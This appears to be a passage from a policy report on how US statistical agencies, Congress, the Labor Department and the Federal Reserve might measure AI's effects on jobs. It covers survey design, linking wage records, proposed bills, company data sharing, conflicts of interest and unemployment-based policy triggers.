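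Economists' priority for the Census Bureau's business surveys is that the questions stay the same. According to the American Economic Association, the Annual Business Survey asked about the use of five AI technologies in its 2018 and 2021 editions, about AI in innovation in 2020, and about AI in firms' processes and methods over a three-year period in the 2019 and 2023 editions. The fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey changed its wording in November 2025, and the reported rate of AI use jumped. When a question has to change, the bureau could keep giving half the sample the old version for a few months, so that researchers could measure the effect of the new wording and subtract it.

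### Linking workers to employers

Adding survey questions would still leave workers' and employers' answers in separate datasets. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, who signed the September 2025 letter, proposed linking firms' survey answers on AI to their actual hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file.

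Employers file wage records with state unemployment-insurance agencies every quarter. The records show what each worker earned and from whom, but in most states they omit occupation and hours. The Foundation for American Innovation would rather add these fields than expand JOLTS, because the records cover nearly every worker. In the customer service example, researchers could study almost all 300,000 young workers instead of 86.

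If wage records included occupations, the Census Bureau could match firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring of young support workers. It could also see whether workers who left found similar work elsewhere. The linked data would be close to what researchers studying payroll records say they need.

The main obstacle is that states, not the federal government, decide what the records contain. Employers would also have to match their job titles to standard occupations. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards for states that collect the extra fields. Without common standards, researchers could have to combine data from fifty states that each define "software developer" slightly differently.

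### Categories that last for years

Even linked records are limited by the categories they use. US agencies give every business an industry code and every job an occupation code. They last revised the industry codes in 2022 and the occupation codes in 2018, before ChatGPT was released, and neither set covers AI in much detail. A company that sells AI agents may have the same code as one that sells accounting software, and a support worker who now spends the day correcting an AI agent's replies is still classified as a customer service representative.

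Official statistics can miss changes in work when occupation codes are out of date. They can also show changes that didn't happen when employers rename jobs. If a company renamed 50 of its 200 support workers "AI operations specialists" without changing their work, the statistics might show 50 fewer jobs in customer service and 50 more in computing.

The industry codes are due for revision in 2027 and the occupation codes in 2028. On the usual schedules, the next revisions would follow in 2032 and around 2038. The CPS began using the 2018 occupation codes only in 2020, so with a similar delay, an occupation that officials leave out in 2028 might not appear in the unemployment figures until about 2040.

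Adding many AI occupations in 2028 would also be risky because some of today's titles may not last five years, and every new category makes comparisons with the past harder. It would be safer to add few categories but store the job titles and descriptions that people and employers give. Statisticians could then go back and count a new occupation once they knew it mattered.

### What Congress has done

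Congress has so far given the agencies more encouragement than funding. The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations law "encourages BLS to evaluate the impact of artificial intelligence on the economy", including jobs lost and created. The senators who wrote in March, led by Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called this a directive, but it doesn't specify a deadline or a survey. Their letter was an attempt to make it more specific. BLS has since published its AI exposure categories for occupations, but these involve no new data collection from workers or firms.

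Warner and Hawley have also introduced the AI Jobs Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, according to *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

The broadest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in December 2025 with support from both parties. These are its main provisions on measurement:

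| What the bill would require | Deadline after enactment | New money authorised for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on AI in five federal surveys, including the CPS and both Census business surveys | 1 year | None |
| Figures on how workers move between occupations, for at least 15 occupations | 18 months | None |
| A Labor Department research hub on AI and work | 90 days | None |
| A prize competition for tests of how far AI can automate jobs | 270 days to begin | $7 million |
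| A programme for companies to share data on AI use voluntarily | Not specified | $7 million |

The bill provides no new money for the provisions that would help official statistics most. The Census Bureau could also drop the figures on job moves if it judged them impractical or too expensive, as long as it published its reasons. An order to revise the business surveys within a year could interrupt the data again. The bill requires the two departments to consult each other on what counts as AI, but does not require them to keep the existing questions. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, who supports the bill, asked the senators at the July hearing for standard definitions.

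Employers who already have to give notice of a mass layoff would also have to say whether AI was a substantial factor, and estimate in good faith the percentage of job losses it caused. This would produce figures quickly, but they could mislead. A company that had lost customers might blame AI to look modern, while another might avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism. A company that only stopped hiring would not file a notice.

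The bill's approach to forecasting is better. The Labor Department would publish a range for employment in each of at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead, normally from the 20th to the 80th percentile of its forecast. If the ranges are well judged, about nine of every 15 results should fall inside them. Repeated misses would be strong evidence that the ranges are badly judged. One bad round wouldn't prove much, because faster AI progress than expected could push many occupations out of their ranges together.

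At the hearing on 29 July 2026, the sponsors were still urging other senators to support the bill.

### Agencies under strain

The agencies would have to take on this work while struggling to maintain their existing statistics. The CPS response rate fell to 64% in November 2025, its lowest in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. A government shutdown had just prevented interviewers from collecting any data for October. The Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026) points out that this also rules out year-on-year comparisons for October 2026. The gap in the series is permanent, which makes it harder to date the start of a fall in young people's employment.

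In 2025 the government eliminated three committees through which outside experts and data users advised the statistical agencies. GAO found that BLS had no plan to replace the committees' regular advice, and recommended that it make one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts threaten the credibility of BLS's figures.

Political pressure is a separate danger. On 1 August 2025, BLS cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures "rigged". His administration has never presented evidence that they were. Seven months later, an acting commissioner was still running the bureau.

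Revisions happen because many employers reply late. In 2024, the first estimate from the payroll survey used replies covering about 60% of the sample, and the third about 90%. In an example from GAO, BLS first estimated job growth for July 2023 at 187,000, then revised it to 157,000 and then to 236,000. After checking the survey against unemployment-insurance records, BLS revised the figure to 184,000 and finally to 148,000. Economists who want quick figures on AI, and politicians embarrassed by those figures, would have to accept revisions like these.

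### What trust in statistics is worth

The dismissal gave researchers a way to estimate the value of that trust. In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) used an index that measures uncertainty about economic policy by counting newspaper articles about it. They compared the index in the weeks before and after the dismissal and tried to remove the effects of other news. To estimate the economic cost, they used an earlier study in which a 90-point rise in the monthly index was associated with a 1.1% fall in industrial production.

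| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index | 378.0 − 251.2 | 126.8 points |
| Rise after allowing for the jobs revisions | Based on past revisions | 118.4 points |
| Share of articles on uncertainty that mentioned McEntarfer or BLS | 47 ÷ 253 | 18.6% |
| Rise due to the dismissal | 118.4 × 18.6% | 22.0 points |
| Fall in output, for one week of higher uncertainty | 1.1% × (22 ÷ 90) × (12 ÷ 52) | 0.062% |
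| Loss of GDP | 0.062% × $31.1 trillion | $19.3 billion |

BLS's budget was $704 million, so the loss was about $27 for every dollar of it, which Bloom and colleagues describe as about $25.

The estimate depends heavily on the third step. Adriana Kugler announced her resignation from the Federal Reserve Board on the same afternoon. If the researchers divide the rise in uncertainty between the two departures according to how many articles named each woman, the loss is $73 billion, or about $104 per dollar. Their preferred share is more cautious, but it could still be too high, since an article about the jobs revisions might well mention both BLS and uncertainty.

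The fifth step is also doubtful. Uncertainty often rises because the economy is already weakening, so a past link between the two doesn't show how much damage uncertainty does. Bloom and colleagues also assume that all of GDP falls as much as industrial production, but factories usually cut output more sharply than schools or hospitals do. If GDP fell only half as much as industrial production, the benefit would be about $14 per dollar. On the other hand, they assume that the extra uncertainty lasted a week, but distrust of the figures may last much longer. Nobody can check the result directly, because the estimated loss of 31,000 jobs is far too small for the payroll survey to detect.

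The $25 compares the damage from a small loss of trust with the bureau's entire budget. It isn't a return on spending, since a larger budget would not have prevented the dismissal. The figure is a good reason to protect the bureau's independence, but it doesn't show whether Congress would be spending well by putting $60 million a year into the household survey. To judge that, someone would have to estimate what better decisions the extra precision made possible.

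### What other countries collect

Official bodies elsewhere also survey businesses about AI, but with different questions. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates an annual survey in which national agencies ask firms with at least ten workers whether they use specific AI technologies, such as software that generates text or recognises images. In 2025, 20% of these firms used at least one, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Statistics Canada asks whether a business has used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months. In the second quarter of 2025, 12.2% said they had.

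The American figure for September 2025 was about 9.6%, but American businesses reported on only the previous two weeks, so the Canadian question would give a higher rate even if firms in the two countries behaved identically. The EU figure leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI less. Governments therefore cannot use these figures to tell whether their country is ahead. They can fairly compare EU members with one another, because those countries all use the same definitions.

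The response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey, a household survey, fell below 20%, and in October 2023 the Office for National Statistics suspended the usual estimates from it, including the unemployment rate. The office had been developing an online replacement for years. BLS cites the experience of Britain, Germany and Canada as a reason to run old and new surveys side by side before switching.

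Unlike the US Current Population Survey (CPS), Canada's labour survey is compulsory. It also samples more than 50,000 households, in a country with about an eighth of the US population. The CPS would need to sample over 400,000 households to match that rate.

Denmark has gone furthest in linking records. Every resident has an identification number, so approved researchers can match survey answers to official data on a person's job, pay and employer, as Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did in their study of chatbots. American researchers could do something similar if the CPS included questions on AI, states added occupations to wage records, and the Census Bureau linked the two.

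## Who holds the data on AI use and who should control it

Linking official records, as Denmark does, would show what happens to workers' jobs and pay, but companies would still hold most of the detailed evidence on how people use AI. Keith Sonderling, then acting US Labor Secretary, acknowledged this in August 2026. "The government does not have the data," he said in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, but he thought large technology companies and other big employers did. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others had signed memorandums of understanding with his department, agreeing to share data on how businesses use AI and how they expect that use to change.

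### The Labor Department's agreements and its AI hub

The detailed terms of these agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders don't know whether a company can choose which figures to send or object to a finding before publication. Memorandums of understanding often aren't legally binding, so a company may be free to stop sharing data at any time. Sonderling said the findings would be public, but the department could keep that promise by publishing a few charts without the figures behind them.

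Sonderling already expects the data to show that AI mostly helps people in their jobs and creates new jobs. He may be right, but a department that chooses what to publish from private data could leave out figures that contradict its secretary, and nobody outside would notice. Official statistics have some protection against this because the agencies publish the same tables on dates they announce in advance. BLS could publish the companies' data in the same way.

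The four companies Sonderling named are also founding partners of the department's AI Workforce Hub, which President Trump's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025. The hub is supposed to combine government and company data, publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of AI impact. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said it would open in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). In July *AI workforce hub*, a page on the department's website, still described it in the future tense.

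The hub does not appear to have opened by early December. On 2 December a task force organised by the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project and the chip company Nvidia proposed an AI data partnership led by the Labor Department and operated by BLS, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). Both organisers are founding partners of the hub, so they would presumably have known if it was already doing this.

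The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had proposed a design for the hub in *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) also published. It has four parts:

1. AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Google, would share anonymised figures on AI use.
2. Payroll and hiring companies such as ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio Labs and Indeed would share figures on jobs, pay and vacancies, which researchers could link to the figures on AI use.
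3. The government would add questions on AI use to its household survey and on AI spending to a business survey.
4. A voluntary committee of leading economists would analyse the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

The department has made some progress on the first two parts. By July its 41 partners included four of the six AI developers (all but Anthropic and xAI) and two of the four payroll and hiring companies (all but ADP and Revelio Labs). They also included Walmart and PepsiCo, two large employers, and Ramp, which can see what its customers spend on AI. No unions were on the list, although Stockton had called them a "really important stakeholder".

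GovAI wants figures that researchers can link by occupation. If OpenAI reported that support workers were using ChatGPT much more, and Indeed reported fewer vacancies for support workers, the hub could compare the two trends. Studies of exposure already make comparisons like this, but they can't show whether the employers using AI are the ones that have stopped hiring. To find out, someone has to match an AI company's business customers to their payrolls by name, and companies are especially reluctant to reveal those names.

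### Three ways to get company data

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would make reporting compulsory, while its *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, from Warner and Ted Budd, would make data sharing voluntary. Economists at the American Economic Association session in January 2025 discussed a research centre that would hold firms' data securely.

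| | Voluntary sharing | Secure research centre | Compulsory reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | AI companies and business customers that choose to | Firms that choose to | Listed companies, federal agencies, and private firms that the Labor Department selects |
| What they provide | Total use by type of task, with region and age group where feasible | Whole datasets | Numbers of people laid off, hired, retrained or not replaced because of AI |
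| How soon | At least 91 days after the period covered | By agreement | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Who can see it | The public, but only after the department combines the companies' figures | Researchers who accept the centre's conditions | The public, within 60 days of the end of the quarter, with some confidentiality for private firms |
| Penalties for firms | None for refusing; a court order for deliberate misrepresentation | None for refusing | None specified |

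### What volunteered data leave out

The Warner–Budd bill would remove many of the reasons a company might have for refusing to submit data. The data it submits would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and federal agencies couldn't hold a refusal against it. But the bill would also prohibit companies from submitting data about particular employers, so nobody could match AI use to payrolls. Companies also couldn't submit anything protected by their contracts or privacy policies, which they write themselves.

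The 91-day rule removes much of the speed that makes private data attractive. The department couldn't receive figures for 1 March until 31 May, while the Census Bureau publishes results from its fortnightly business survey about a month after collecting the answers.

The figures could also change merely because another company joined. Suppose one AI company reports 100 million conversations a month, 40% of them about coding. A second company then joins with 300 million, 10% of them about coding. The published share would fall from 40% to 17.5%, although nobody had changed how they used AI. The bill partly deals with this by asking new participants for two years of past data, which BLS could use to recalculate the earlier figures. Outsiders couldn't recalculate them, because the department would not be allowed to publish any company's data separately.

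Selective sharing causes a worse problem. Suppose 100 firms introduce an AI agent for customer service. Thirty of them cut their support staff by 20% and the other 70 cut nobody, so the average reduction is 6%. If only 10% of the firms that made cuts share their data, but half of the others do, researchers see three firms with cuts and 35 without, and calculate an average reduction of 1.6%. Doubling the number of participants in each group would give the same wrong answer, so having more partners doesn't by itself make the data representative.

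Accurate figures can mislead without context. In November 2026 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, told a Federal Reserve conference that twice as many new businesses were starting on Stripe each week as a year earlier (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). The Census Bureau's count of applications to start a business rose only 12.1% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, according to EconoTimes. Both figures can be right, because they cover different things and different months. But Stripe may have won customers from its rivals, and an economist who doesn't know Stripe's market share can't tell how much of the increase is new business activity.

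Letting an outsider see the data isn't always enough. After Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, readers had to trust METR's judgement.

### A secure research centre

At the American Economic Association session, economists said that firms seemed to be getting less willing to share data, and that some backed out at the last stage of negotiations. People at board level usually make the decision, and they want guarantees that nobody will identify the firm, that access will be secure and that the firm's intellectual property will be protected. They also worry that research might appear to contradict the firm's financial reports. For example, a company that had told investors AI cut its support costs by 20% might not welcome a study that found a 2% cut.

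A research centre could offer every firm the same guarantees, so researchers wouldn't have to negotiate them each time. It would also let several teams study the same firm. At present, researchers can rarely share a firm's data, so other economists can't easily check their results.

Firms could still refuse to join, but the centre could estimate how much their absence skewed its data. Official records contain the size, industry and job growth of firms that refuse as well as those that join. If the firms that refused had been cutting jobs twice as fast as those that joined, the centre's data would probably understate displacement. Researchers would need the statistical agencies' help to make this comparison, because outsiders can't see individual firms' records.

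The Economic Measurement Research Institute, which the National Bureau of Economic Research launched in 2025, has some of what is needed. It brings together statistical agencies, businesses and academics, with $7 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) over four years. But according to the NSF summary of the award, its first projects are about retail prices, gig work, intangible investment and research spending in manufacturing, not how firms use AI. The institute also plans five grants for buying data, which might help because a company that won't give its records away may be willing to sell them, though it would still choose which ones to sell. The award averages $1.75 million a year, about 0.25% of BLS's budget, and a centre holding data from hundreds of firms would need much more.

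### Compulsory reporting

When he and Warner announced their bill, Hawley said AI was "already replacing American workers" (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The findings section of Warner's separate, voluntary bill instead states that AI's most immediate effects are on tasks and skills, and that it isn't eliminating whole occupations.

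Mandatory reporting would stop firms with bad news from opting out. But the Hawley–Warner bill would make employers decide which layoffs were "substantially due" to AI, and GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can do this reliably.

The bill would capture more than a count of layoffs because it also covers jobs that a firm decides not to refill, but only if somebody held the job in the previous quarter. A growing company that would have hired 20 more support workers, but used an AI agent instead, would not report those jobs. About 800,000 of the estimated 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs are jobs like these, which employers never created. The bill also doesn't require firms to report the ages or occupations of the people affected, so it wouldn't show whether young workers were losing out.

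The existing count of layoffs that employers blame on AI gives some idea of what the bill would produce. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 142,393 such job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of all the cuts it recorded and 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports these figures and quotes the firm's Andy Challenger saying that AI was "back in a big way" in November after three quiet months. The monthly count probably depends heavily on which large companies announce cuts and how they choose to explain them, since employers are unlikely to have stopped using AI for three months and then started again.

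Compulsory reporting is further along in the states. Three already require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to Giella. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a broader bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August the bill's sponsors and labour leaders were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, as the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows.

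A better law would make companies report facts and leave researchers to work out the causes. An employer knows when it introduced an AI agent, what it pays for it and how many people work on its support desk. If BLS collected those facts from every large employer, researchers could compare early adopters with later ones. The Hawley–Warner bill would let the Labor Department collect the information it requires through an existing survey, which would be a sensible place for these questions too. Researchers could study detailed records in a secure centre, from firms that agreed to provide them, and use the compulsory data to check how typical those firms were.

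### The Federal Reserve's task forces

The Federal Reserve has its own reasons for wanting company data. If AI lets workers produce much more, output can grow faster without causing inflation. The Fed may keep interest rates too high if it fails to notice this change, or too low if it expects a productivity boom that doesn't arrive.

Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, announced five task forces in June 2026. Each has three outside leaders and support from Fed staff (Rugaber, *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*, 2026). One is looking for new sources of information and better methods to give policymakers a more accurate and up-to-date picture of the economy. Its leaders are the economists Raj Chetty of Harvard and Kevin Murphy of Chicago, and Doug McMillon, a former chief executive of Walmart (Federal Reserve, *Data Sources*, 2026). Chetty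 has used huge datasets to follow families' economic fortunes over decades.

Another task force is studying how AI affects productivity and jobs. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its leaders as Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies; Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive; and Charles Jones, the Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. Neither task force appears to have reported by early December. Warsh asked all five task forces for recommendations by the end of the year, but warned in October that some might be late.

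Andreessen previewed his views at the November conference, arguing that both utopians and doomers would be disappointed because regulation and weak competition prevent rapid change in health care, education and housing. Erik Wexler, who runs the hospital group Providence, gave some evidence against this at the same event. He said AI transcription was saving some of his doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

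The task force can draw on more than executives' accounts. The Federal Reserve's own economists had already reviewed the evidence, mostly in June. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effects on jobs and productivity so far looked small, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had older causes. If the task force sees much larger effects, it should be able to identify the newer or better data that explain the difference.

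### Experts who work for AI companies

Six Democratic senators objected that all three leaders of the productivity and jobs task force have financial ties to the AI industry. In a letter published by Senator Warnock's office (2026), they asked Warsh to add worker representatives without such ties before the task force makes any recommendations. Warsh had said that he wanted leading experts who might disagree with one another, and he pointed out that one of the three was an academic. He was referring to Jones, who currently works for Anthropic. The programme in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) included 13 speakers from outside the Federal Reserve, none of them from a union.

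There is a good case for including insiders, because they know what AI systems can do and which records companies keep, and so can tell the Federal Reserve what to ask for. The best studies of how people use ChatGPT and Claude exist because the companies gave their own economists or outside colleagues access to the data. Workers' representatives would also have an interest in the answer, since unions want to protect their members' jobs, but they would know things that executives might not, such as whether staff spend the time AI saves correcting its mistakes.

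A financial interest matters most when an employer would gain from people believing a claim that outsiders can't check. Andreessen's forecast is less suspicious than his position suggests, because an investor in AI has little to gain from predicting that its economic effects will be disappointing. His explanation deserves more scrutiny, because companies he invests in could benefit if governments relaxed the regulations he blames. But economists can check it by comparing how quickly similar businesses adopt AI under different state rules.

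Jones attended the November conference but didn't speak, which Andreessen said was because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Jones's research gives strong reasons to doubt that AI will make the economy grow very fast, and the audience would have benefited from hearing them. Companies can restrict what their economists say in public even when those economists don't want to promote the company's products.

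The same test applies to the economists at AI companies who signed "We Must Act Now". Their employers have a commercial interest in its message, but the statement doesn't depend on private data, and hundreds of economists would still support it if every signer from an AI company withdrew. Anton Korinek's role is harder to dismiss as a concern, because he helped to organise the statement and now works at Anthropic. But he had already made much the same argument in the research agenda he published with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal in September 2025, so his current job probably doesn't explain his views.

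Claims based on a company's internal records need more caution. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its research and development, but nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. Anthropic's economists could do more to advance the statement's aim of understanding AI by persuading the company to let independent researchers attempt it and publish their findings.

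## Whether evidence can arrive in time to guide policy

Better data help a government only if they arrive while it can still prevent much of the harm. People who want evidence before policy and people who would rather wait and respond to problems both assume that the data will arrive in time. Whether they are right depends on how quickly the harm builds up, how small a change the statistics can detect, and how long governments take to act.

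### What a warning is worth

Timing matters a great deal in this invented example. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will cause severe disruption costing $100 billion, and a $30 billion programme would prevent all of it. A government that runs the programme now pays $30 billion for certain, which equals the expected cost of never acting (30% of $100 billion).

A perfect early warning would let the government pay for the programme only if disruption was coming, which cuts the expected cost to 9 (0.3 × 30). In practice, some of the harm would probably happen before anyone noticed:

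expected cost of waiting = chance of disruption × (harm before the warning + cost of the programme)

If 50 of the harm happens before the warning, the expected cost is 24. If 70 happens before it, the expected cost is 30 again, so the warning has no value.

The chance of disruption matters as much as the delay, and forecasters disagree about it:

| Chance of disruption | Never act | Act now | Act on a perfect warning | Act after 50 of the harm |
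|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 3 | 8 |
| 30% | 30 | 30 | 9 | 24 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 | 18 | 48 |

If the probability of harm is 10%, waiting for even a late warning is much better than acting now. If it is 60%, the government should act now unless it expects the warning before 20 units of harm have occurred. Two people who agree about the quality of the statistics could therefore disagree about whether to wait for them, because they assign different probabilities to the harm.

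A government can also pay to respond faster. Suppose the chance is 30% and it spends 3 on staff, software and legal authority, so that help arrives when the harm has reached 20 instead of 50. Its expected cost falls from 24 to 18, including the 3. This saving is the best argument for Andrew McAfee's "capabilities". Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) similarly suggest, in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, that Congress could start a small, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance now and expand it if AI displaces many workers.

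### How small a change the statistics can detect

Suppose the Current Population Survey contains 1,200 records a month for young workers in jobs exposed to AI. This number is also invented, but with one respondent for every 3,500 people it would represent 4.2 million workers, which is plausible. If the survey were a simple random sample, the calculation would be:

- Sampling error in one month: 1 ÷ √1,200 = 2.9%
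- Error in the difference between two independent months: 2.9% × √2 = 4.1%
- Smallest change distinguishable from chance with 95% confidence: 4.1% × 1.96 = 8%

An 8% fall is a large change to need before a survey can detect it. In the payroll data, the shortfall in young people's employment in exposed jobs grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months, so their employment in those jobs fell by just under 5% relative to their peers. At that pace, an 8% fall would take about a year and a half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally uses 90% confidence, which lowers the detectable change to 6.7% but produces more false alarms.

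The survey's actual design makes some comparisons easier. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, three-quarters of the sample is the same from one month to the next, and half is the same as a year earlier. If the March sample includes too many employed young programmers, the April sample probably will too, so part of the error cancels out when the two months are compared. With a correlation of 0.6 between the two months' errors, the smallest detectable change would fall from 8% to about 5%. Comparisons over a year benefit less because the samples overlap less.

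The survey's sampling method also makes changes harder to detect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first selects counties or groups of counties, and then households within them. Neighbours often depend on the same employers, so 1,200 records collected this way contain less information than 1,200 records from people chosen at random across the country. If clustering raised the variance by half, the smallest detectable change would rise from 8% to nearly 10%.

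*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco, uses 12-month averages to reduce noise, which delays any warning. If employment in a group suddenly fell by 12%, the average would be only 3% lower after three months.

Payroll data can reveal much smaller changes. The ADP sample that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use covers at least 3.5 million employees a month, of whom roughly 140,000 would be young people in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. By the same formula, a sample of that size can detect changes as small as about 0.7%. Results are also available quickly. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported results for June on 12 August.

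Bharat Chandar, one of the three, has worked with both sources. In Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, he recalls that a couple of months before the first payroll study, he used the household survey and found no major disruption in the most exposed jobs. But when he narrowed the analysis to groups such as software engineers aged 22 to 25, the samples were too small for him to conclude much.

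However, the formula accounts only for random variation, not for differences between ADP's clients and other employers. A government relying on payroll data might detect a 1% change within two months but need another year or more to find out whether it had also happened in the rest of the country.

### Chinese imports and the pandemic surveys

Economists took about a decade to recognise how badly Chinese imports had affected some American workers. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. US manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to about 14 million at the end of 2003, and the monthly payroll survey recorded the fall as it happened. But the US had also had a recession in 2001, and factories were automating, so the job count couldn't show how much of the fall imports had caused.

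David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson circulated an influential study in 2011, and published it in 2013, that attributed about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. Dynan and colleagues write that much of the policy discussion came only after many of the consequences had become deeply entrenched. They blame the time it takes to collect and analyse data, and the time policymakers then need to agree on a response.

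A faster job count would not have helped much, because Autor and his co-authors had to connect imports to particular local labour markets, much as researchers now need to connect AI use to particular employers. The United States already had a programme for workers displaced by trade, but it failed to reach many of them, so an earlier warning might not have helped them much.

The pandemic surveys of 2020 are a more encouraging example. They show that a statistical agency can create a useful national survey in about two months if it has the money and permission. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. The Census Bureau began its Household Pulse Survey on 23 April and published the first results on 20 May. It began its Small Business Pulse Survey on 26 April and published the first results on 14 May. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey later replaced the business survey.

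The Household Pulse Survey's speed limited what it could show. Fewer than 4% of the households invited to the first round took part, and the bureau had no answers from before the pandemic to compare with theirs. A survey that begins after AI has disrupted an industry would lack a baseline too. It may also be harder to identify the cause of job losses than it was in the pandemic, when everyone knew why restaurants were closed and when the disruption had started. A quick survey could measure how many people use AI, but not whether they had lost their jobs because of it.

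Quick data did not guarantee quick help either. Anthropic (2026) points out that many states' unemployment insurance systems could not handle the number of claims, took months to implement emergency extensions, and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

### How a trigger would work

A trigger is an indicator value, fixed in advance, at which a stated policy takes effect. It removes the months or years that legislators might spend arguing about a response, although it can't make the data arrive sooner. The law would have to specify the indicator, the threshold, how long the indicator must stay past it, the policy that starts, and when that policy ends.

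The United States has had a programme like this since 1970. Extended Benefits lengthens unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high. Under the basic rule, the share of insured workers claiming benefits must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% above its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. The comparison with previous years is a serious weakness if AI causes lasting job losses, because the earlier rates would soon be similarly high and the extra benefits would stop. Anthropic says the programme's triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and suggests an automatic extension that works the same way in every state.

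Several people and companies have proposed triggers for AI policies since The Argument suggested preparing automatic stabilisers in December 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* included safety nets that expand when disruption passes set thresholds. The same month Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, proposed an "AI dividend". According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), the payments would begin if AI meaningfully displaced American workers, and would be funded by a tax on AI use, shares in leading AI companies and changes to the tax code. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes the indicators that would start the payments.

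| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Disruption caused by AI | No figure in the list of ideas | Cash, training and wage insurance |
| Bores's AI dividend, as described by Citizens Union | Labour force participation, pay in affected sectors, or productivity growth without job growth | "Sustained" or "rapid" changes | Direct payments |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Mainly the unemployment rate | About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance and training grants |
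| | | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits and payments for basic needs |
| | | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps with new taxes |
| Dynan and colleagues, July 2026 | Unemployment, or capital's share of income | A preset level, with no figure | Help for displaced workers, or public purchases of company shares |

Anthropic gives the only numbers, and even its highest threshold is unclear. The official monthly unemployment rate peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, but estimates for the worst year of the Great Depression are around 25%. The difference between those rates is about 17 million people in today's labour force. Anthropic also has an interest in which figure is used, because the policies it might support at that level include taxes on AI use.

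The 10% threshold is also high. If the unemployment rate started at about 4%, some 10 million more Americans would have to be unemployed for it to reach 10%.

### Testing triggers against scenarios

Scenario planning can expose a badly chosen trigger before anyone relies on it, because planners can check whether it would start the right policy in each of several futures. Dynan and colleagues provide four scenarios for the next 30 years, without estimating how likely they are:

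| Scenario | Extra growth in total factor productivity | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points a year | None | The top fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points a year | 2% | The top fifth |
| Owners of capital gain and many jobs disappear permanently | 1 point a year | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

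In the last scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and labour force participation falls by 4. Starting from about 4%, the unemployment rate would reach only about 6%, well below Anthropic's 10% threshold, even though 6% of workers were no longer employed. Most of them would have stopped looking for work and so wouldn't count as unemployed. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

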